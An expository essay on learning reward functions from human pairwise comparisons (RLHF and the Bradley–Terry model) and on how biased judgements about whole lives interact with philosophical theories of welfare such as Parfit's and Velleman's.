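# Learning reward functions from people's stated choices when their judgements about their own lives are biased

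## Stated choices, rewards and welfare

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a way of training an AI system on human comparisons. People look at two options and say which they prefer, a statistical procedure finds a scoring rule that fits their answers, and the system then learns to behave in ways that score highly. For language models the method usually goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Most companies that build such models depend on it heavily to turn a predictor of text into an assistant, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) note in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*

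The options are usually small things, such as two replies to a question or two clips of a robot moving, but the same procedure could be used to compare two lives, or two ways the rest of one person's life might go. A system that advises people on medical treatment or a change of career would need scores for options like these. People who compare lives may give too much weight to how a life ends or to their own circumstances on the day they are asked, and they may judge their own life too favourably. If so, a scoring rule that fits their answers well will contain the same errors.

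### Rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. At each step it takes an action in some situation and receives a number. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers to situations or actions. For a self-driving car, it might give a small positive number for every metre travelled towards the destination and a large negative number for a collision.

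A trajectory is a whole course of events, step by step, and the sum of the rewards along it is its return. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write this as

G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … + R(s_T−1, a_T−1, s_T)

where τ is the trajectory, each s a situation, each a an action and R the reward function. Training searches for the way of acting with the highest expected return. (Many systems also shrink later rewards by a fixed factor, which the formula leaves out.) A segment is a short stretch cut from a trajectory, and the sum of the rewards along it is the partial return.

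Summing like this assumes additivity, meaning that the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its parts, each fixed independently of the others. That assumption may be good enough for a drive across town, but it is a substantive claim about a life. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that a reward function of the usual kind cannot easily express the wish to keep a promise, or the value of a coherent life story, unless the designer carefully includes the relevant history in the description of each situation.

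### Why designers ask for comparisons

Writing a reward function by hand is harder than it looks. Knox and colleagues took nine published reward functions for self-driving cars and calculated the return each gives to a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and to a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving beats staying parked when the crash rate is about 2,000 times the researchers' rough estimate for drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds.

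Reward functions are hard to write even for simple tasks. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 experts to write one for an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and it was meant to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible well fed. More than half of the experts (53%) wrote a reward function whose best strategy was significantly different from the one they intended. They tended to score each situation by how good it looked, but the algorithm adds up the scores from every step. For example, if "hungry but not thirsty" earns at least as much as having eaten, the best strategy is to stand at the water and keep drinking.

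People can often recognise the behaviour they want even when they cannot specify it. Presumably all of those car researchers would have picked the parked car over the crash if they had seen the two side by side. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built a training method on this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person sees two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marks one as better, marks them as equal, or declines to compare them. A program fits a reward function to all the answers so far, the system trains on that function, and the process repeats with new clips. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. With about an hour of such feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, and it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for that movement by hand.

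They could have asked for marks out of ten, but they found that comparisons were easier for people in some tasks and just as useful for learning. Developers of language models have since taken the same approach. Some may also collect ratings, but almost all train on pairs of answers labelled only as chosen and rejected, according to Lambert's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns those pairs into scores.

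An answer of this kind is a stated choice, meaning that a person reports which of two described or displayed options they prefer or would choose, without then having to live with it. This hardly matters when people compare clips of a robot, but when they compare lives, their answers are never checked against what living those lives is like.

### From answer to preference to welfare

If a designer wants the scores to measure welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it, three conditions must hold. The answers must express people's preferences, those preferences must track their welfare, and the fitted function must capture both, including for options that nobody compared.

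People's answers don't reveal their preferences when they answer without having a view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found 44 cases in a large feedback dataset where the same person had scored the identical exchange more than once and the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The paper attributes 25 of the 44 cases to "non-attitudes", answers with no opinion behind them, and 14 to preferences that people formed on the spot from whatever struck them at the time. In another dataset, one person gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for the same sabotage of a nuclear reactor.

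These are scores rather than comparisons, and there are only 44 cases, which the authors selected for being inconsistent. The authors also accept that people probably have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. But few people have a settled view on whether a long life with a dull end is better than a shorter one without it, so they may well make up an answer on the spot.

Even a firm answer does not show which question the person was answering. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose, a liking, or a judgement with everything considered. A comparison does not record which of these the person meant, why they preferred one option, or how strongly. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read 1,500 short statements from people in 75 countries about how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some meant claims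 with sources, some meant expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views. Someone who picks one life over another may likewise mean that it is better to live, more admirable, or better for the family.

The gap between preference and welfare is of a different kind. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, treat preferences as evidence of what is good for people only when people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, illustrates the conditions with a poisoned drink. A person's refusal to drink is good evidence about her welfare if she knows what is in the glass, can judge that dying would be bad for her, and is choosing with her own good in mind. She may drink because she has never heard of arsenic, or because she is too distressed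 to judge. She may also understand all this and drink anyway, to prove to the authorities that the water supply of millions is contaminated. In a milder case, a hungry person who gives her sandwich to a starving stranger makes no mistake, but her choice is still no guide to her own welfare.

Everyday use of AI offers plainer examples. *Positive Alignment* (2026) mentions people who prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding.

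Checking whether someone judges her own good well requires some idea of what is good for her. According to Hersch, Hausman relies on platitudes for this, such as that enjoyment helps and illness hurts. Hersch objects that platitudes can equally support other measures, such as surveys of life satisfaction, and so do not settle which measure to trust when they conflict. That seems right, and it matters especially for judgements about lives, because the cases of most interest are the disputed ones.

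The fitted function can go wrong even if every answer is a perfect guide to welfare. It may match the comparisons closely and still produce bad behaviour, because training pushes the system towards situations that were rare in the data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* calls this an error-regret mismatch, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible behaviour. An additive function, which sums independent parts, also can't fully reproduce people's answers if they care about the order of events. Nor does a good fit prevent the earlier failures, because a function that closely fits mistaken answers reproduces their mistakes.

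### Noise and bias

Noise is error that averages out over many answers, whereas bias shifts answers in one direction and remains however many are collected. Christiano and colleagues allowed for noise by assuming that people answer at random on 10% of questions. Under that assumption, someone who always prefers the left of two clips would pick it 95% of the time, and a few dozen answers would show the preference clearly. But if 70% of people pick the worse of two lives because it has a more cheerful ending, the wrong ranking might not show in ten answers but would look certain after ten thousand.

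Most choice models represent noise with a rationality parameter, β, which sets how reliably people pick the option with the higher score. Lowering β makes the modelled choices more erratic without biasing the errors in any direction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore argue that such models cannot account for systematic departures from good choice, such as the effects of wording or an excessive fear of losses.

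In a real dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent raters judged content about 13 points less harmful, out of 100, than the more consistent ones. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The less consistent raters therefore differed systematically from the others, rather than just scattering around the same average. The consistent raters were not necessarily right, since a person can be consistently wrong, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

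### Two lives

For example, Life A might be 60 very good years, each worth 9 to the person who lives it, and Life B the same 60 years followed by 5 mildly pleasant ones, worth 3 each. The numbers are invented, but the pattern comes from an experiment in which psychologists had people rate imaginary lives with and without such an ending.

| | Years | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life A | 60 at 9 | 540 | 9 |
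| Life B | 60 at 9, then 5 at 3 | 555 | about 8.5 |

B has the higher total and A the higher average. B contains everything in A plus five years that the person enjoys, which counts in its favour. But the timing of good things may matter as well as their sum, and that could favour A, because B ends with the years when well-being is lowest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a life that starts badly and improves, which some philosophers think better than one that goes downhill, even if the totals are equal.

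Suppose most people choose A. The two lives are identical for their first 60 years, so a function that adds up yearly rewards can rank A higher only by giving each mildly pleasant year a negative reward. A system that maximised this function would treat such years as something to prevent. Whether that is a disaster or a fair reading of what people want depends on whether their choice was biased, which depends on what welfare is.

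### What "biased" means on each account of welfare

The standard division of theories of welfare comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), as *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* explains.

Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that its pleasure outweighs its pain. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, the value of an experience depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. A choice is then biased if it gets the balance of pleasure wrong. If the 9s and 3s measure pleasure, B is better by 15 and everyone who chose A made a mistake, however sure they were. Adding up pleasure this way also has a less comfortable result. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an oyster that feels even faint pleasure and lives long enough eventually has a better life than a fulfilled human who lives 80 years. Many people say they would choose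 the human life however long the oyster lived, and a simple hedonist has to call them biased too.

Preference theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Some versions give priority to wishes about the shape of one's life as a whole, and some count only what the person would want if fully informed. On these theories, choosing the less pleasant life is not in itself a mistake. An answer is biased if it differs from the preference that counts, for example because the person misread the description or knew too little. The encyclopedia's example is an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk, having no idea what life as a cook or a gardener would be like. But someone who understands both lives, thinks it over and still wants A has made no mistake, and A is better for that person. Correcting answers towards informed preferences also means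 applying what *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) calls a "corrective lens or filter" to the observed preferences, so the result no longer depends on the data alone.

Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person beyond the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. Critics find this elitist, since people may neither enjoy nor want what is on the list. On this account, a choice is biased if it overlooks or misweighs these goods, so whether a choice between A and B is biased depends on what the last five years contain. If they include a close friendship, a person who rejects them to get a neat ending may be wrong even when informed, calm and settled, though the choice may be right if a well-shaped life is itself on the list.

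Some stated preferences involve an error on all of these accounts. If someone prefers life A to life B under one description, but B to A under another description of the same two lives, at least one of those preferences is mistaken.

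## How the Bradley–Terry model turns choices into scores

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952 as a way to rank things by comparing them two at a time. Ernst Zermelo had studied the same model in the 1920s to calculate tournament results, and chess ratings still use a version of it. The model gives each option a numerical score, and the chance that one option beats another depends on the difference between their scores. When people compare lives, a life "wins" each time someone says they would choose it.

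### Hidden scores and random errors

On this model, a person choosing between lives A and B has a hidden score for each, R(A) and R(B). At the moment of answering, a random error shifts each score up or down. Perhaps the person skims a line of one description, or happens to be in the mood for adventure. They pick the life with the higher total, so they choose A when

R(A) + e_A > R(B) + e_B

where e_A and e_B are the two errors. Economists call this a random utility model. If d stands for R(A) − R(B), the person chooses A whenever e_B is smaller than e_A + d. The chance of that depends on how the errors are distributed. Bell-shaped errors give a model that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927. To get the Bradley–Terry model, the errors must follow a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided curve often used for the largest of many random quantities. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias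 (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, start from this assumption.

The chance that a Gumbel error falls below x is exp(−e^−x). To find the chance of choosing A, take each possible value x of e_A, multiply its density by the chance that e_B is below x + d, and add up over all x:

P(A over B) = ∫ exp(−e^−(x+d)) · e^−x · exp(−e^−x) dx

Substituting t = e^−x turns this into the integral of exp(−t(1 + e^−d)) from zero to infinity, which is 1/(1 + e^−d). Dividing both errors by the rationality parameter β makes people more reliable as β rises, and the formula becomes

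P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

With β = 1, equal scores give a 50% chance of choosing A. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

There is no particular psychological reason to assume Gumbel errors, and much of their appeal is that they give a simple formula. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a broader family of models in which each option has a random score. Economists know the same formula as the binary logit. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) traces the methods now used to train language models back to Daniel McFadden's work on logit choice in the 1970s.

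### Fitting the scores

In practice the answers are known and the scores are not. The usual method looks for the scores that make the observed answers most probable, which means minimising the loss

L = −Σ log P(chosen option over rejected option)

with one term for each answer. If the current scores give B a 73% chance and the person picks B, the term is 0.31. If the person picks A instead, it is 1.31. Large penalties for confident mistakes push the scores towards the answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward, and any statistics package can do it for a handful of options. With only two options, the best fit is the one whose predicted share equals the observed share. The fitted difference is then just the logarithm of the odds, log(share choosing A / share choosing B).

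When the options are trajectories, the score of each is normally its return, as Muslimani, Du and colleagues explain in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026). The person compares whole trajectories (or segments, where it is less clear what they are judging), and the program infers rewards for the individual steps. Using the return as the score builds in the additivity assumption before anyone has answered a question.

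### What the answers leave open

The Bradley–Terry model predicts choices from the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves its predictions unchanged. The answers therefore determine the scores only up to an added constant, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* The zero point is arbitrary, so a score of zero doesn't mean that a life is neither good nor bad.

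If people compare options only within separate contexts, each context has its own free constant. In Rawat's example, an operator can keep or replace an engine. The true reward for keeping it is 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, but a common method for recovering rewards from preferences returns 0.24 and 0.30. The method gets the gap between keeping and replacing right at each mileage, but wrongly scores keeping the engine higher at high mileage than at low mileage. Similarly, if each person compares only ways their own life might go, we can't tell from their answers whether one person's life is better than another's.

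Adding a constant to the reward for each year, however, changes the difference in return between lives of different lengths. An extra 2 per year raises the return of the 60-year Life A by 120 and that of the 65-year Life B by 130. The constant cancels only when both options last equally long. So we can't learn from comparisons between stretches of equal length whether an ordinary year is worth having at all, which we need to know to value B's five extra years.

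We also can't determine β and the scale of R separately from the answers, because the formula contains only their product. A difference of 1 in R with β = 1 predicts the same choices as a difference of 2 with β = 0.5. Most programs set β to 1. The scores are then in units of noise, so a large difference means that people agree about which option is better, not necessarily that it is much better. Almost everyone would take eleven pounds over ten, so the fitted difference would be large, though the extra pound matters little to most of them. This is presumably part of why *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

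### The two lives again

Suppose B really is the better life, as a simple hedonist would say, by 1 unit on the model's scale. With β = 1, 73% of people choose B, and the other 27% choose A only through random error. Fitting the model to these choices still recovers B's true advantage, because the logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1.

Now suppose everyone also dislikes a weak ending, and that this takes 1.5 off B's score when they judge it without making B any worse to live. The judged difference is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so only 38% choose B. The fitted difference settles at −0.5, and A comes out ahead. Collecting more answers narrows the range of likely results around this wrong value:

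| Number of answers | Range that holds about 95% of fitted differences (B minus A) |
|---|---|
| 100 | −0.90 to −0.10 |
| 1,000 | −0.63 to −0.37 |
| 10,000 | −0.54 to −0.46 |
| 100,000 | −0.51 to −0.49 |

The true value, +1, is far outside all of these ranges. Small samples are more likely to rank the lives correctly, because noise sometimes cancels the bias. The chance that most people pick B is 28% with five answers and about 0.5% with 101.

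A function that adds up yearly rewards has to assign the whole −0.5 to B's last five years, at −0.1 each. A system trained on that function would avoid such years even in the middle of a life, where nobody had objected to them.

Noise alone could not have produced this result, because lowering β never takes the share choosing B below 50%. If the dislike of weak endings lowered B's perceived value by only 0.6, 60% of people would still choose B. The fitted model would then rank the lives correctly but put B's advantage at 0.4 instead of 1. That error could still matter, for example if a system had to decide whether five more years were worth a painful operation.

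Checking the fit against new answers doesn't reveal the error either. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing a reward model on comparisons held back from training, and checking whether its predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. The wrong scores pass both tests. Their average loss on new answers is 0.66, while the true scores average 0.94, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving each option a 50% probability. Choosing between the two models on predictive accuracy would therefore mean rejecting the correct one.

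A different loss can protect against some kinds of error. Muslimani and colleagues propose one that measures how well the order of the returns matches the answers and caps the penalty for any one disagreement. They prove that, in the limiting case, label noise does not change which reward function is best, even if some pairs are much harder to judge than others. But the proof requires that, for every pair, fewer than half of the answers are wrong. In the example, 62% are wrong, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

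People would have given the same answers if A were truly better by 0.5 and nobody were biased, or if B were better by 3 and the bias toward A were 3.5. The fit returns the sum of value and bias, and choices alone can't separate the two. This limitation applies well beyond the Bradley–Terry model.

### When no scores fit

In the example so far, the Bradley–Terry model is true because people choose according to a score plus Gumbel error. A test of the model's form would therefore not reveal the problem, which is that the score isn't welfare. Real answers often fit the model less well.

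The model strongly constrains how choices between different pairs relate to each other. If 73% choose A over B and 73% choose B over C, then 88% must choose A over C, because the score differences add. Real preferences can even form cycles, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes to different features dominating different comparisons. People might choose A over B for its ending, B over C for its length, and C over A for its friendships. No three scores can fit this cycle, because A's would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. If 73% of people make each of these choices, and they face each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three lives the same score and predicts 50% for every pair instead of 73%.

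Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimising the usual loss finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real choice frequencies, meaning the share of people who prefer each option in each pair. They assume nothing about hidden scores. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another, averaged over pairs according to how often each appears in the data. If some scores fit the frequencies exactly, the procedure finds them. Otherwise, the result depends on which pairs the designer asked about and how often. Asking more often about lives with weak endings could then change the scores of all the lives, even if nobody's preferences had changed.

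In simulations, one set of choices followed the Bradley–Terry model and another violated it. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the choices that followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for those that violated it. The scores became about equally stable in both cases, so stable scores are not evidence that the model is right.

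Rawat finds a similar ceiling in a simulated job search, where a worker compares stretches of possible careers. Jobs differ in wages and in amenities such as flexible hours. A reward function of the correct form, with a single unknown number, led to decisions worth 99.9% of the best possible value after 25 comparisons. A function that treated all jobs' amenities as equal stayed at 91% even after 5,000 comparisons.

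In another of Rawat's simulations, two groups of voters compare six options, and everyone prefers one particular option to another very similar one. The fitted function, a weighted sum of two features, ranked these two options in the wrong order in all 30 runs when there were 2,000 comparisons per pair. It made this mistake less often with fewer comparisons. A reward function for lives is also likely to be a restricted formula of some kind, so it may reverse a preference that everyone asked shares.

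### Hidden context and the Borda count

People often answer the same question differently, and so does the same person on different days. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects an answer but isn't given to the reward function "hidden context". It can be the person's identity, the date, or whatever causes an irrational choice. When people compare lives, it would include their age, health and mood, unless these are recorded and given to the reward function.

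They prove that the standard fit then ranks options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the average chance that people prefer it to the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly, and a function free to give each option any score. One of their examples has three options, whose values vary with the hidden context:

| Option | Value | Average value | Borda count | Fitted score |
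|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 in 60% of cases, otherwise 0 | 6 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| Y | 3 in 90% of cases, otherwise 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| Z | always 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |

X has by far the highest average value, and 60% of answers favour it over Y and 60% over Z. Yet Y gets the top score, because 90% of answers favour it over Z. (The fitted scores come from applying the ordinary loss to these frequencies, with Z's score set to zero.) Without Z, the fit would put X first, so whether one life outranks another can depend on which third life was in the survey.

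Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, apart from some odd cases, the fit orders options by average value despite hidden context if the resulting variation is independent and follows the same distribution for every option. A dislike of weak endings breaks this condition because it affects only lives that end weakly.

Suppose some people's dislike takes 1.5 off B's score and everyone else judges B correctly. The ranking of A and B reverses once about 65% of people share the dislike. If only 40% share it, 59% of all people still choose B.

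No method can always recover an option's average value from comparisons. Suppose option P is always worth 0. If option Q is worth 3 half the time and −1 the other half, its average value is 1, so it is better than P on average. If Q is instead worth 1 half the time and −3 the other half, its average value is −1, so it is worse. In both cases half of the answers favour Q, so the data are identical and any method must get at least one case wrong.

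Pairwise comparisons also hide how opinions are distributed. For example, half of one population might rank three lives X, Y, Z and the other half Z, Y, X. In a second population, half might rank them Y, X, Z and the other half Z, X, Y. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, but everyone's second choice is Y in the first and X in the second. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, recovering the distribution of preferences among people who differ requires rankings of at least three options.

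Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest fitting a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score, with a wide range being a sign of hidden context. They tested this on a dataset in which some choices were based on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. In one version of the method, the option itself explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed. This drop revealed the mixture even though the method was given no information about it. The method would be less useful against a bias that everyone shares, because a shared bias doesn't make people's answers disagree.

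### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues study the same problem when some people feel more strongly than others. In their example, 70% of people gain 1 from an option and 30% lose some larger amount. If the loss is 10, the option is worth −2.3 on average. But the majority, whose preference is mild, choose it 73% of the time, so it wins about 51% of answers and gets a positive score. Making the loss a thousand times larger would barely change this, because the minority already rejects the option almost every time. For normally distributed data, they show that the standard fit weights people by how variable their answers are, so people count less the more strongly they feel.

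The proposed remedy, the sign estimator, changes only the loss. It looks for the scores that get the fewest answers the wrong way round, counting every mistake equally rather than penalising confident ones heavily. This ranks options correctly by average value if individual values are spread symmetrically around the average. Because the method ignores the strength of each preference, it recovers the order of the options but not how far apart they are. It also learns more slowly. Its error shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of answers, so halving the error takes about eight times the data.

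A test of the sign estimator used 200 simulated people, each a language model prompted with a real person's survey answers, to compare replies from a chatbot dataset. The standard fit differed from the group's true average preferences on 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator on 8%, even though the symmetry condition did not hold exactly. This is a useful gain, but it was measured against the preferences of simulated people.

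The sign estimator would also correct the example with X, Y and Z, because X wins a majority against both Y and Z. It would not correct the 70–30 example, where the values are far from symmetric and the majority favours the worse option. For lives A and B, the estimator amounts to a majority vote. If everyone takes 1.5 off B for its ending, 62% vote for A, so the estimator ranks A first.

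## Preferences over a whole life and preferences over its parts

The Bradley–Terry model can score anything people compare, from a single morning to a whole life. Relating the score of a life to the scores of its parts usually relies on additivity, the assumption that the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Most research on learning from human feedback assumes additivity, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Philosophers have disputed this assumption for decades, and much of their argument starts from an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*.

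### Local and global preferences

Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) calls a preference global if it is about one's whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole. A local preference, such as wanting a coffee now, is about a particular moment, experience or event.

A preference theory of welfare can use these in two ways. A summative theory counts every desire people have about their own lives. It gives each fulfilled desire a positive number and each unfulfilled one a negative number, larger for stronger desires, and adds them up. A global theory counts only the global preferences. Parfit tests the summative version on an imaginary drug:

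1. Someone injects you with the drug, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection.
2. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, though it would become very painful if you did not fulfil it within an hour.
3. You have ample supplies, so you fulfil it at once every morning.
4. The injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful, and you spend the rest of your days as you do now.
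5. You would prefer not to be addicted and you always regret it, but this wish is much weaker than the desire you have each morning.

Suppose that satisfying the morning desire adds 10 to your total each day, and frustrating your wish not to be addicted subtracts 2 (the numbers are invented). You then gain 8 a day, or nearly 3,000 a year, so a summative theory implies that the person who injected you did you a favour. Parfit finds this implausible, and most people would probably refuse the drug.

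A reward function fitted to everyday choices would have the same problem, because the data would contain 365 firm choices a year for an injection and perhaps one answer against being addicted.

Parfit rejects repairing the theory by ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. People in great pain strongly desire that the pain stop, and they would prefer not to have this desire. The repaired theory would ignore it and so imply that the pain is not bad for them.

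Parfit's solution is to count only global preferences. When you decided you would rather not be addicted, you already took the morning desires into account, so there is no need to count them again. He supports this with a choice between fifty years of extremely high quality and an endless life that is always just worth living. If an excellent year is worth 100 and a drab one 1, the drab life has the higher total after 5,000 years. Parfit would still prefer the fifty years and thinks they would be the better life.

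### Do only global preferences count?

Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, defends the summative view against both cases. He first objects that the definition of "global" is unclear. Parfit's hope of becoming a philosopher was a major desire, but it was not about his whole life. A single injection is also a part of a life, and you can consider it as a whole. The morning desires would then be global too, and Parfit's theory would have to count them. Survey writers face the same difficulty, since a year is a whole compared with its days but a part compared with a life.

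Heathwood also doubts that the addiction case makes sense. You want the injection very much, you know when you are getting it, and you still want it while it happens, yet you are supposed to feel no pleasure. On Parfit's account, an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. The injections should therefore be pleasant, which would make the drug much like a morning coffee that you love and can always get. The word "addiction" suggests some harm, but Parfit's description rules it out. This is a good reply to the case as Parfit tells it. Still, Heathwood accepts the link between desire and pleasure for only one sense of "desire", so Parfit's point might still hold for a drug that caused a bare compulsion.

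Global preferences can also be worse guides than local ones. Heathwood imagines someone whose severe religious upbringing left them with a preference against certain innocent pleasures, which they regularly enjoy anyway. It would be best to lose the aversion, but if they can't, he thinks they should enjoy the pleasures and put up with the weaker frustration of their global preference. Parfit has a partial answer, because his theory appeals to what people would prefer if they knew the relevant facts. But an aversion like this might persist even if the person knew all the facts, and a survey records only the preferences people have when they answer it.

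The preference for fifty excellent years may be a mistake as well. Heathwood asks us to compare that life with one twice as long in which each year is about 95% as good. The longer life seems clearly better. A life twice as long again, with years 95% as good as those, seems better still. After 90 such steps, each year is about 1% as good as at the start, and if every step was an improvement, the last life is better than the first. That last life would last around 6 × 10²⁸ years, over a billion billion times the age of the universe. The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart accepted a similar conclusion in 1927 and thought people resist it partly because they cannot properly imagine such durations.

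Someone who agrees with every step but still prefers the fifty years to the final life has cyclic preferences. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can fit these preferences, and a global theory based on them as stated would imply that each life is better than the other.

Even someone with a clear and settled preference about their whole life may prefer a life that is worse for them. In another of Heathwood's examples, a billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a drug that will gradually make you want them. In the new life, you would get far more of what you wanted at the time than you do now. Heathwood believes he would be better off accepting, but says he would refuse.

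Finally, some beings have no view of their life as a whole. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) assumes that a cow cannot think of itself as lasting through time, and so cannot care which sequence of good moments it gets. He concludes that a cow can fare well or badly at a given moment, but its moments do not add up to anything, "not even to zero". A theory that counted only global preferences would do worse, since it would provide no basis for evaluating even a single moment of the cow's life. It could still apply to a person who takes each day as it comes, because Parfit also counts the preferences people would have in other circumstances, but that does not help with a creature that could never form global preferences.

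### Additivity and the shape of a life

For a life of T years, additivity means that

U(life) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where U is how good the life is as a whole for the person living it, and each r is the value of one year, which depends only on what happens in that year. It follows that changing the order of the years makes no difference, and that a given year adds the same amount to any life. Health economists rely on the same assumption when they add up QALYs, which are years of life weighted by health.

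Two very short lives with yearly values of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 8, 6, 4, 2 both add up to 20 and average 5, so they are equally good under an additive theory. Velleman describes two full-length lives with the same shapes. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth and ends with success and a peaceful retirement, while the other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in misery. He thinks most people would judge the life that improves to be better even if the totals were equal.

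Velleman argues that the judgement is at least reasonable, without insisting that it is right, whereas additivity would rule it out before anyone had thought about the two lives. The judgement could still be a bias, since experiments have found that people give a lot of weight to endings.

He adds that if lives were additive, a happy childhood would permanently raise the lowest value a life could end up with. But nobody who has read the first few chapters of a biography thinks that its subject is "already fifteen years to the good".

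If the uphill life is better, the simplest way to make it score higher is to give later years more weight. With weights of 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, the uphill life scores 24 and the downhill life 22. Philosophers have proposed more specific rules, which Fletcher reviews in *All's Well That Ends Well?* Michael Slote gives extra weight to the prime of life. Joshua Glasgow and Frances Kamm hold that improvement is good in itself, and Glasgow adds that decline is bad in itself. Fletcher himself proposes that well-being at the very end of a life counts for more than at any other point.

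Velleman thinks no rule of this kind can work, because what matters is the story that connects the events. He suspects that a politician who knew nothing else about their life would not care whether they had ten successful years in their thirties or their fifties, but would care whether the success came at the end of a long rise or just before a fall. He also compares a politician whose years of struggle end in an election victory with one whose struggle ends with a lottery win and early retirement. Both could have yearly values of 2, 4, 6, 8, but the victory makes the struggle worthwhile and the lottery win makes it pointless. Any formula that uses only the yearly values, even one that accounts for their order, would give these two lives the same value.

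In another example, Velleman compares two lives that each include ten troubled years of marriage. In one, the couple divorces and the person has a happy second marriage. In the other, the troubled years lead to happiness in the same marriage. Velleman allows that the person may be equally well off at every moment in both lives, but thinks the life with one marriage may be better because its bad years were not wasted.

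Fletcher doubts that a life's story fully explains why an improving life is better. He describes two short lives that sheer misfortune cuts off in early adulthood, one rising from deprivation to early triumph and the other falling from bliss to deprivation. He thinks the rising life is better, and that neither its story nor the importance of the prime of life can explain why. If only the trend counts, fitting a reward function takes little more than data on how each year compares with the last, but if Velleman is right, it takes data on how events in different years were connected.

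Velleman rejects additivity but does not side with Parfit. He thinks people have interests both in how they are doing at each moment and in how their whole life goes, and that neither kind of interest simply overrides the other.

### Can the sum be saved?

Defenders of additivity can say that people who prefer the uphill life have not accepted that the totals are equal. Perhaps these people assume that misery in old age is worse than misery in childhood, so that the last 2 in the downhill life should be a 1. Velleman replies that people would instead explain their preference by saying that, other things being equal, it is better for a life to improve than to get worse.

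Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, offer a more ambitious defence. They count how a moment looks in light of the past, and what the person can expect of the future, as part of that moment's value. If an actor wins an award after 25 years in obscurity, those years make the win worth more, both at that moment and for as long afterwards as it matters. On this view, changing the slope of a life always changes its total. The uphill life's later years might really be worth 7 and 9, in which case its years add up to more.

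A drawback of this defence is that it counts only expectations of the future, not what actually happens. It implies that if an athlete trains hard for a championship and loses through bad luck, the training was worth exactly as much as if they had won. Hersch and Weltman accept this, and compare it to judging an investment by its expected return. They also accept that a physicist's life is no worse if a fluke ruins his lifelong project after his death.

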